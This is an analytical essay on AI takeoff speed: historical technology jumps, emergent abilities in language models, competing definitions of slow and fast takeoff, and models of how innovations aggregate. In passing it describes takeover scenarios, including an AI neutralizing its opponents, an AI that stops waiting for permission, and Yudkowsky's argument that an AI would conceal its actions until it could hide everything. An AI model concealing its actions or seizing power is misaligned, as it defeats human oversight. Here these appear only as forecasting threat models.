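Finally, measuring less often makes jumps look bigger. Suppose progress suddenly becomes ten times faster. With yearly measurements, the first new point shows ten years of progress in one year, a jump of nine years, which falls below AI Impacts' threshold. With measurements every two years, it shows 20 years of progress in two, a jump of 18 years, which exceeds it. The points in the book production data are 50 or 100 years apart, so Grace doesn't find it very surprising that some are a century ahead of the curve.

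People also differ in how often they look at a technology. One of Sempere's readers objected that with enough archival digging and hindsight, anything can be made to look continuous, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* similarly complained about people who pick the metric and time window to fit a narrative. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to people who want to find jumps. The best protection is to choose the metric, scale and trend before looking at the new point. Korzekwa separates the question of how technology progressed in the past from the question of what a forecaster at the time should have predicted. AI Impacts has concentrated on the first. To answer it, Korzekwa argues, one should draw the best line through the earlier points and measure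 how far the new point is from that line. AI Impacts' figures are therefore only a rough guide to how surprised people should have been.

### Ten large jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts began by collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed discontinuously. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for historical data on related metrics and dropped many suggestions for which they found none. This left 38 trends in about 21 areas. They found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead, and ten of these produced jumps that were both large and robust:

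| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
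| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Of the other 53 events, five were robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. The remaining 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, and often more than a hundred, but their trends were too noisy or sparse for this to be remarkable. Grace thinks the data contain many small errors, though she would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten.

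Few of the ten did much for the economy at the time. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that the gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody wanted one, in which case the jump was in demand rather than technology.

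This fits a broader pattern in which metrics jump more often when they measure something other than a technology's main purpose. AI Impacts classified 16 of its trends as features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, and found 32 large jumps in them, counting both robust and non-robust ones. Six other trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none had a large jump. The sample is small, and AI Impacts went looking for jumps, but the pattern makes sense. When many people are already trying hard to improve a metric, they have usually taken the easy gains, but a neglected metric can jump as soon as somebody cares about it.

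Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since people had been trying to make stronger explosives for centuries. The weapons relied on a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars building them. The superconductor also came from a surprise in basic physics, but Grace is unsure whether basic science is especially prone to jumps or produces enough discoveries for a couple to be on the list. A technology may also jump because all its parts have to work together.

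Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily that a 2008 point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current wave of AI, was only a few years ahead of trend, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

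### How common jumps are

Before finishing this work, AI Impacts called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low" and found no convincing reason to expect AI to be different. By 2020 Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. Of the 38 trends, 32 per cent had at least one large, robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. These figures are at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to jump.

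Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including condoms, candles and radar. He read up on each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump, which would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

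Sempere's list is more representative, but he usually had no data series and relied on judgment. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities would make him see too many. He also counted some beginnings, such as the Wright brothers' flights. AI Impacts excludes these because any metric that starts at zero has to leave it, and that first step technically counts as infinitely many years of progress. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study offered a partial check covering eight of the 50 technologies, seven of which Sempere had rated as big jumps. It found large, robust discontinuities in three. If three in seven of all his big jumps are discontinuities of this kind, the rate is about 10 per cent, close to his own adjusted figure.

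People began to dispute the base rate of big jumps in arguments about AI after a long online discussion in 2021 between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Sempere complained that 5 per cent kept coming up in the discussion, while his own rate was much higher. One commenter replied that 24 per cent was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but that the argument was about a jump when AI reaches roughly human level. Someone can consistently put the first probability at 24 per cent and the second at 5 per cent.

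Sempere's own numbers support this. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI would ever make a large, robust jump to 30 per cent. If AI is the kind of technology that makes such jumps, he put the chance of one at perhaps 2 per cent a year. Multiplying these gives 0.6 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent for the five years around human-level AI, which is slightly less than the figure he was objecting to.

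The calculation assumes that a jump is equally likely in any year, but people who expect one near human level usually have a specific reason. The commenter thought a jump was less likely because researchers have worked hard on AI for decades and have probably already found many of the easy large gains, and because nobody can point to anything that should cause one. The second reason seems weaker. According to Grace, people seem to have realized that nuclear weapons were possible only once the weapons were already well worth developing at a huge scale, so a few years earlier nobody could have pointed to the cause of that jump either.

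### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some jumps occur because a metric doesn't reflect progress below a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed ocean liners didn't average until around 1909. But the plane couldn't cross an ocean, so it didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Planes kept improving, and in 1919 one had the range to cross without stopping. It was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped in a single day, although planes had been improving for 16 years. Grace points out that someone watching the separate trends could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far.

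Researchers had much the same argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. The paper lists dozens of examples, including arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply. Many people took such jumps as evidence that dangerous abilities could appear without warning.

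Wei and colleagues had suggested that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this the main argument of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly right answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also made image-processing networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them in a similar way.

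The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a problem takes several steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the answer. With 20 steps, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the twentieth power. Let each generation of models gain exactly 10 percentage points per step:

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Correct answers, 5 steps | Correct answers, 20 steps |
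|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 3% | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 59% | 7% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 69% | 16% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 79% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 56% | 10% |
| 6 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

On a test of 100 twenty-step problems, the first three generations would probably score zero, the fourth about 1, the fifth about 10 and the sixth about 82. From these scores alone, the ability would seem to appear almost from nowhere, although every generation improved by the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, the sixth generation's gain is the smallest in the column. It multiplies the expected score by about 8, while the third generation multiplied it by more than 20. Detecting those early gains takes a much larger test. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance.

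Wei replied on his blog that people who ask an arithmetic question want the right answer, so partial credit for a nearly right one measures something they don't care about. He has a point, because a computer program with one fatal bug may be worth nothing, and for someone who needs the program, the last column of the table is the right measure. The jump in usefulness can therefore be real, but Schaeffer and colleagues are right that anyone who measured accuracy per step could have foreseen it.

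*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their error at predicting text instead of their size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until this error fell below a certain level, and only then improved, even with scoring rules that give partial credit. So scoring doesn't explain every case, although these curves show a bend, where the rate of improvement jumps rather than the level of performance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) showed that training small models further on a task makes the bend appear at smaller sizes. In some cases, this was enough to predict where the bend would come for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

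These graphs plot scores against a model's size, compute or prediction error, not against time. Kulveit warns that a jump in terms of learning need not be a jump in time. If developers double the size of their largest models every year, an ability that appears over a tenfold increase in size takes more than three years to arrive.

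## Speed: rate of progress, length of takeoff and starting date

When people call AI progress fast, they may be talking about any of four quantities:

- The slope of the aggregate curve today, which they often give as a doubling time.
- The acceleration of that curve, meaning how quickly the doubling time shrinks.
- The takeoff duration, or the calendar time between two stated levels of capability.
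- The timeline, or the date at which AI first reaches a stated level.

Slope and acceleration can point in opposite directions. Suppose capability doubles every year in one field, while in another the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The second field starts out half as fast. It catches up after about eight and a half years, and it completes a thousandfold gain in 8.9 years instead of ten. (Feedback from AI into AI research could shorten doublings in this way.)

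People mix up duration and timeline more often. In one hypothetical world, AI reaches human level in 2030 and goes far beyond it by 2045. In another, the same two events happen in 2050 and 2051. Takeoff lasts 15 years in the first world and one year in the second, but the first world still gets AI far beyond human level six years sooner, and it has much better AI in 2040. One LessWrong commenter compared this to driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday or flying there on Friday. The driver may arrive first, but it would be odd to call flying slower. The same commenter admitted that people do say a pizza will arrive "faster" if they order it now.

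### Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson

Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. He measures from when AI is roughly at human level to when, as Barnett reports in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, its intelligence is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The classification doesn't depend on the date of the takeoff or the shape of the curve of AI progress.

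It is hard to say when a takeoff starts, because AI is likely to pass people at some tasks long before others, and there may be no particular day on which it reaches human level. For this reason Tobias Baumann, another writer in Barnett's catalogue, prefers to track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. He also allows for "economic time", which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, so that a year in which output doubles counts as much longer than a year in which it grows by 3 per cent.

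Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The four-year period has to end by then because otherwise any one-year doubling would also count as a four-year one. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 per cent. On Hanson's figures, the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years, so a "slow" takeoff begins with growth almost four times as fast as in the industrial era, the fastest in history, and then speeds up by at least another factor of four. Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

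His test measures the shape of takeoff as well as its duration, so it can classify the longer of two takeoffs as "fast". In one invented economy, growth jumps from 3 per cent to 19 per cent a year and stays there for four years, and then output starts doubling every year. Christiano would call this takeoff slow, because output doubles over those four years. In a second economy, growth jumps to 15 per cent and stays there for ten years before the yearly doublings start. Output quadruples over the ten years, but it doesn't double in any four-year period within them, so this takeoff is "fast", although people had six more years to see it coming. The test partly reflects duration because it requires some years of very rapid growth before the even faster growth, but it also depends on whether growth passes through that intermediate stage at all.

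The historical version of the test depends only on the shape of the growth curve. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many, and finds two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A doubling that took 6,000 years is therefore a precedent for fast takeoff, while the Industrial Revolution isn't. The early estimates are very sparse, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first acceleration that abrupt in 5,000 years.

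Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily do all of them. This starting point is earlier than Bostrom's. "Could readily" means that the AI is good enough and that there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed, whether or not anybody has deployed them. Davidson chose this period because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about AI that is still below human level but already hugely important.

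His probabilities, all of which assume that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, depend on which tasks he counts and on how hard such AI is to train:

| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if training takes 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
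| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks longer when measured on AI research tasks because Davidson expects AI to automate those first, so the measured period starts earlier. The last column shows that duration and timeline, though separate quantities, can change together. If full automation needs less compute, it comes earlier and takeoff is shorter.

The length of takeoff depends on the gap between the starting and ending levels of capability as well as on the rate of progress. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to train as AI able to do a fifth of tasks. He thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years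 at hundredfold growth. The size of the gap is even less certain. According to Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's estimates for it run from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion. At 22-fold growth a year, which crosses the 10,000-fold gap in about three years, the smallest gap would take nine months and the largest almost seven years, so two people who agree about the rate could still disagree about the length of takeoff by a factor of nine.

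### Does slow takeoff mean a larger impact, sooner?

Christiano wrote in 2018 that slow takeoff seems to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". He was comparing takeoffs that end at the same time. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, then in a slow takeoff weaker AI is already causing enormous growth in the late 2030s, whereas in a fast one 2038 still looks fairly normal. Alexander makes the same point with graphs in which the slow curve is higher than the fast one all the way up.

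In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this phrasing in the essay "disingenuous". He objected that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how intelligence scales, which is one of the things the two sides disagree about. On the graph he thought correct, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later. He said people who expect slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to come later, counting from 2021.

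Christiano and Yudkowsky are each right about their own comparison, since Christiano holds the end date fixed and Yudkowsky counts from the present. Yudkowsky's comparison is the useful one for estimating how many years are left, particularly as Christiano expected takeoff to be late as well as smooth. Christiano's is more useful for planning, because it bears on whether superintelligence will arrive in a world that powerful AI has already transformed or in one much like today's.

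### Better words, or numbers

In 2024, Arnold complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that the word "slow" had wasted a lot of time on LessWrong and would soon mislead policymakers, who would take it to mean longer timelines. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. He also accepted "hard" and "soft", and objected to "continuous" and "discontinuous" only because he thought they had too many syllables to catch on.

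His readers agreed more about the problem than about the solution. Some thought "smooth" still sounded as if ordinary people would have time to keep up. One cared mostly about how long takeoff lasts, which neither "smooth" nor "sharp" conveys. Another had always taken "fast" to mean a steep curve, and suggested "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff and "soon" or "late" for when it starts.

Several readers wanted to replace the adjectives with a start point, an end point and a number. One proposed counting from when senior government officials realize what is coming to when AI systems are capable of taking over. Another would start when AI triples the available research labor and stop when it makes the best human scientists obsolete. A third gave three numbers, apparently for successive stretches of the curve. This reader's own estimates as of mid-2024 were 1.5, 1 and 0.5 years. The reader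 put a researcher friend's at 4, 2 and 0.1, and other people's at more like 20, 80 and never.

Numbers seem clearly better than adjectives, because no single adjective conveys that the friend expects a later start than the reader but a much more abrupt finish. People would still argue about whether AI had reached the start point, but they would be arguing about the same thing.

### Output or capability

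Christiano chose world output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. Economists also already measure it. The most detailed case against using it comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on AI Impacts' historical check and now forecasts at the AI Futures Project.

Kokotajlo argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI capabilities would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but there is little reason to expect the two to follow after the same delay. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products, build factories and run AI more cheaply than they can hire people. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Governments might also keep their best AI off the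 market. Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850.

He describes two scenarios in which judging takeoff speed by output gives the wrong answer. In one, AI makes visible progress for years and everybody is alarmed, but robots and self-driving cars take so long to spread that growth jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period at 30 per cent. Christiano's test classes this takeoff as fast, even though people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government pools the country's computing power and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff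 counts as slow although the warning came too late.

Kokotajlo prefers to call takeoff slow to the extent that it comes with small failures to learn from, many different AI systems, widespread concern, several competing projects and a world that is already visibly strange. He admits that this definition has no precise criteria, which is a drawback because two people could live through the same takeoff and never agree on whether it was slow.

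Output can also lag for an arithmetical reason. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 per cent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. After four years the AI part is still less than a fifth of the economy, and total output is up by 38 per cent. Total output then almost quadruples over the next two years. No four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. If the AI part triples every year instead, takeoff is slow. AI grows at a steady rate in both cases. The calculation assumes that AI does little for the rest of the economy. If AI made everyone else much more productive, total output would rise earlier.

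Output statistics can hide enormous differences in technology. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, the same basket costs 55 per cent of what it did. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50 per cent.

In the extreme case, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent until AI abruptly killed everyone. Judged by output alone, this would fall under what Barnett calls "no takeoff", a label he coined for people who doubt that AI will speed up growth much. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system as a one-year doubling of output, and on that reading he was sure no four-year doubling would come first.

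The probability people give to fast takeoff also depends on how they define it. In online discussions in 2021, Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance by his own definition. Kokotajlo gave 70 per cent on an intuitive definition and 85 per cent on Christiano's.

Davidson estimates the growth of AI's capabilities and of its impact separately. If AI does what people want, he expects it to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to doing more than 95 per cent, compared with about three years for the same increase in what it is able to do. Impact would lag because companies are slow to adopt new technology, workers will resist, and people will be wary of handing over decisions. If AI has goals of its own, he expects its impact to grow faster than its capabilities, because its impact could jump when it stops waiting for permission.

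### What forecasters count now

Recent forecasts mostly use capability milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts dates for a series of them, including the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that, in the project's work, takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and takes a year and a half at full speed.

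Full speed means that AI companies divide their computing power as usual and face no regulation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same 18 months, half of a company's compute goes to making AI more capable and 5 per cent to safety. Such a takeoff duration is partly a forecast about policy. *Risk Ceilings* defines the path a company would follow if nobody intervened. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models what happens if companies agree to hold back, which lengthens the 18 months to 69 in the paper's baseline.

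*Prizes* also includes a 36-month takeoff as "a slow case". Bostrom would have called that moderate and reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. The two periods have different end points, since beating every top expert is easier than outthinking humanity as a whole, but that hardly explains the whole change in what people mean by "slow".

Some researchers still measure takeoff by its effects on the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that definitions of takeoff still vary among researchers. It adds that the gradual and rapid views may be closer than they look, because under many modelling assumptions AI substantially transforms the world before it fully reaches human level.

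In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier model of AI timelines Davidson built on, suggests a measure of speed that falls between capability and output. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028. This is a rate of progress that people outside AI companies would feel directly. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving itself while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the making of chips and machines, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. She suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect it to speed up research only modestly, or merely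 to keep research from slowing down.

Cotra thinks the length of takeoff is now the main disagreement about AI risk. Ten years ago people argued about whether human-level AI was decades or a century away, but today even many skeptics expect something they call AGI within ten years. These skeptics can agree with the most worried forecasters about the timeline and still expect a takeoff so long that the word "takeoff" hardly applies. If they are right, a six-month lead in AI matters about as much as a six-month lead in any other technology, but if takeoff is fast, it could amount to centuries of progress in weapons.

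## How innovations of different sizes add up to a curve

A simple model shows how the sizes of innovations affect the speed and smoothness of the aggregate curve. In the model, innovations arrive randomly and independently, at an average rate of λ a year. Each one adds some amount X to the natural logarithm of capability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying improvements, so a doubling always adds 0.69 and a 10 per cent improvement always adds 0.095.

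About λT innovations arrive in T years. If E[X] is their average size and E[X²] is the average of their squared sizes, then:

expected log gain = λT × E[X]

relative scatter = √(E[X²] ÷ λT) ÷ E[X]

Relative scatter is the standard deviation of the log gain divided by its expected value. When it is low, progress is similar from year to year, and the curve looks smooth.

Speed depends on the rate at which innovations arrive multiplied by their average size, so a field grows just as fast with ten times as many innovations that are each a tenth as large. Smoothness depends on how many innovations arrive and how unequal their sizes are, because calculating it involves squaring the sizes, which gives the largest innovations extra weight.

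The earlier comparison was between a world with a thousand improvements of 0.7 per cent a year and a world with one doubling every two years on average. A third world also has a thousand improvements a year, with the same average log size as in the first, but the sizes are very unequal. They follow a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1.5, so the largest tenth supply about 59 per cent of the gain.

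| World | Average growth in a year | Scatter over a year | Scatter over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal steps a year | 1,070-fold | 3% | 11% |
| One doubling every two years | 1.4-fold | 141% | 490% |
| 1,000 unequal steps a year | 1,070-fold | 10% | 34% |

In the world of doublings, about 61 per cent of years pass with no progress. In the third world, surprisingly, the curve is fairly smooth even though the innovations are lumpy. The median improvement raises capability by only 0.23 per cent, while the largest in a typical year raises it by about 30 per cent. But so many improvements arrive that good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a year. They cancel out less over a month, when only about 83 improvements arrive.

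Scatter is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the effective number of innovations. In the third world, a thousand unequal innovations produce a curve as smooth as about 105 equal ones would. The inequality cuts the field's effective number by about nine-tenths, but leaves more than enough for a smooth curve.

The model also shows that one innovation is unlikely to put a field with many innovations far ahead of its trend. In the model's third world, an improvement of 30 per cent is worth about two weeks of average progress. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, which would require an innovation 10,000 times the average size. At a thousand innovations a year, one that large would occur about once in 360 million years. With the same inequality but only ten innovations a year, the innovation would need to be 100 times the average size, and one that large would occur about once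 in 1,500 years.

Each doubling equals two years of average progress, so even the doublings fall short of ten years. If a field has always advanced in jumps, its trend already includes them.

### Where averaging fails

The formula for scatter works only if the average of the squared sizes is finite, which it isn't for a power law with a tail exponent below 2. If the exponent is between 1 and 2, adding more innovations still smooths the curve, but slowly. A thousand times as many innovations would normally cut the scatter by a factor of about 32, but with an exponent of 1.5 they cut the typical scatter only by a factor of 10. Big jumps are also much more common. In a field with a thousand innovations a year, ten-year jumps come about once in 5,000 years if the exponent is 1.5, compared with once in more than three billion years if it is 3.

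When the exponent is below 1, averaging no longer smooths the curve. The largest innovation always supplies a sizeable share of the total, so a million innovations give a curve as jagged as a thousand do. Most of the financial returns that Scherer and colleagues studied had exponents below 1, which might suggest that innovation in general should produce jagged curves.

One reason it might not is that nothing real has an infinite tail. If innovations have a maximum size, averaging works eventually, though it may take more innovations than the field will ever have.

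The other is that those exponents describe amounts of money, while the model adds logarithms. Suppose each innovation multiplies capability by some factor, and the factors follow a power law that starts at 1. Their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Whatever the exponent, the total from a thousand of these innovations has a scatter of 4.5 per cent, not much more than the total from a thousand equal ones. So heavy-tailed factors can produce a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, while equally heavy-tailed amounts that add together may not. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI, because improvements in computing efficiency usually multiply.

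Averaging also depends on innovations arriving separately. Suppose a company in the first world keeps its thousand improvements secret and releases them together at the end of the year. Its staff see a smooth curve, but everyone else sees no progress for a year and then a 1,070-fold jump. If it releases them in batches of 100, the public curve is about as rough as one with ten innovations a year, with a scatter of about 32 per cent. Someone who sees only the public curve can't tell one huge idea from a hundred small ones released together.

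### Parts that are useless alone

Small innovations can also produce a jump without any secrecy if none of them is useful without the others. Suppose a technology has 20 parts and researchers work on all of them at once. Each part takes a year on average, but the actual time varies by chance. The researchers will typically have half the parts after eight months, 19 after 2.6 years and all 20 after 3.6 years. If each part adds a twentieth of the value, progress is quick at first and then tails off. If the technology needs every part to work, the same arrival dates leave its value at zero for 3.6 years, after which it jumps to its full level.

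Fission has a threshold of this kind, which depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear pile to pass the threshold, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. It had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, so the intensity doubled 14 times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. If *k* had been 0.9994, about a tenth of a per cent lower, the reaction would have died out.

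*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses fission to argue that a quantity can rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly. The article accepts that the length of task AI systems can complete has followed a roughly exponential curve, as measured by the research organisation METR.

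The comparison is also reassuring in one way, because people can sometimes see a threshold coming. In a pile just below the threshold, each neutron from an outside source leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Physicists can track this rise to estimate when the pile will pass the threshold, as Fermi's team did while adding layers to theirs. Anyone who measured only useful power would have had no warning. So whether a threshold surprises people depends partly on whether they know what to measure.

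Neural networks sometimes learn in a similar way. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built internal features that did little to improve their performance, then suddenly mastered the whole task. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a related result by Okawa and colleagues, in which an ability appears suddenly because its success rate is the product of the success rates of several skills that each improve smoothly, much as in the twenty-step problems.

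Yudkowsky has long expected a threshold like this in AI research. In a passage quoted by a reader of his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he predicts a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do, and says that being able to rewrite its own source code would not be enough. The reader objected that he seemed to assume an AI would consist mostly of code.

The size of an innovation can also depend on how much computing power is available when somebody finds it. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, asks whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power smooths out lumpy insights, because brute force can partly make up for a missing idea. If they are complements, an idea is worth more when there is more computing power to use it with, so the same discovery makes a bigger jump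 if it comes later.

Sorting a list shows how large the second effect can be. A simple method called insertion sort needs about n²/4 comparisons to put n items in order, while merge sort needs about n × log₂n. The two differ little for 20 items, but merge sort is about four times as efficient for 100 items and about 12,500 times as efficient for a million. If nobody had thought of merge sort until computers could handle a million items, the same idea would have produced a far bigger jump in efficiency.

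Ngo tentatively guesses that the two were substitutes in AI when researchers built a lot of specialised knowledge into their programs. He suggests they may now be complements, because researchers mainly look for ideas that make better use of computing power. If he is right, the sizes of past AI innovations are a poor guide to the sizes of future ones.

### Does a slightly worse version always come first?

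Many people who expect smooth progress argue that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. Christiano relied on this in "Takeoff speeds", arguing that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world almost as much and that investors would want to pay for it. If it is worth spending some amount on an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could merely transform it.

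Martin explains why this usually holds for technology. Most technologies combine many smaller innovations, and they usually work fairly well without some of them. Even if each innovation goes abruptly from not working to working, the technology as a whole improves smoothly. He allows exceptions for technologies that don't work until every piece is in place, and for those with so few people working on them that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row.

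Guns are his example of the normal case. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it was slower and less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed, and progress sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution without a clear jump.

Aircraft fit both exceptions. There are few intermediate steps between gliding and powered flight, and few people were working on flight. Martin mostly credits the lack of competition, which let the Wright brothers build a wind tunnel, a light enough engine and a control system within a few years.

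Nuclear weapons are his purest case of a technology that needs all its pieces. He says that without the calculations for an implosion, the Manhattan Project would have had some mostly useless metal. That goes too far, because the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima needed no implosion. It fired one piece of uranium into another to reach a critical mass, which no design could do without.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect the value of a technology to grow smoothly even when there is a technical threshold. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second. Gun makers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and would probably get there while it was still very expensive. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get little more for their money than before. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical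 argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it, though nuclear weapons seem to fit.

The argument assumes that people know about the threshold in advance. Nobody will pay a hundred times more for a faster bullet before finding out what it can do.

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there is usually a slightly worse version of an innovation, but denied that its effects are usually only slightly smaller. An AI built with 19 of the 20 crucial insights needn't have 95 per cent of the intelligence of one built with all 20. Small differences can also matter because the world has thresholds. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 per cent of Amazon's market value. This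 last example is weaker, because one firm can take most of a market while online shopping as a whole grows smoothly. It is better evidence that small differences can produce a local lead.

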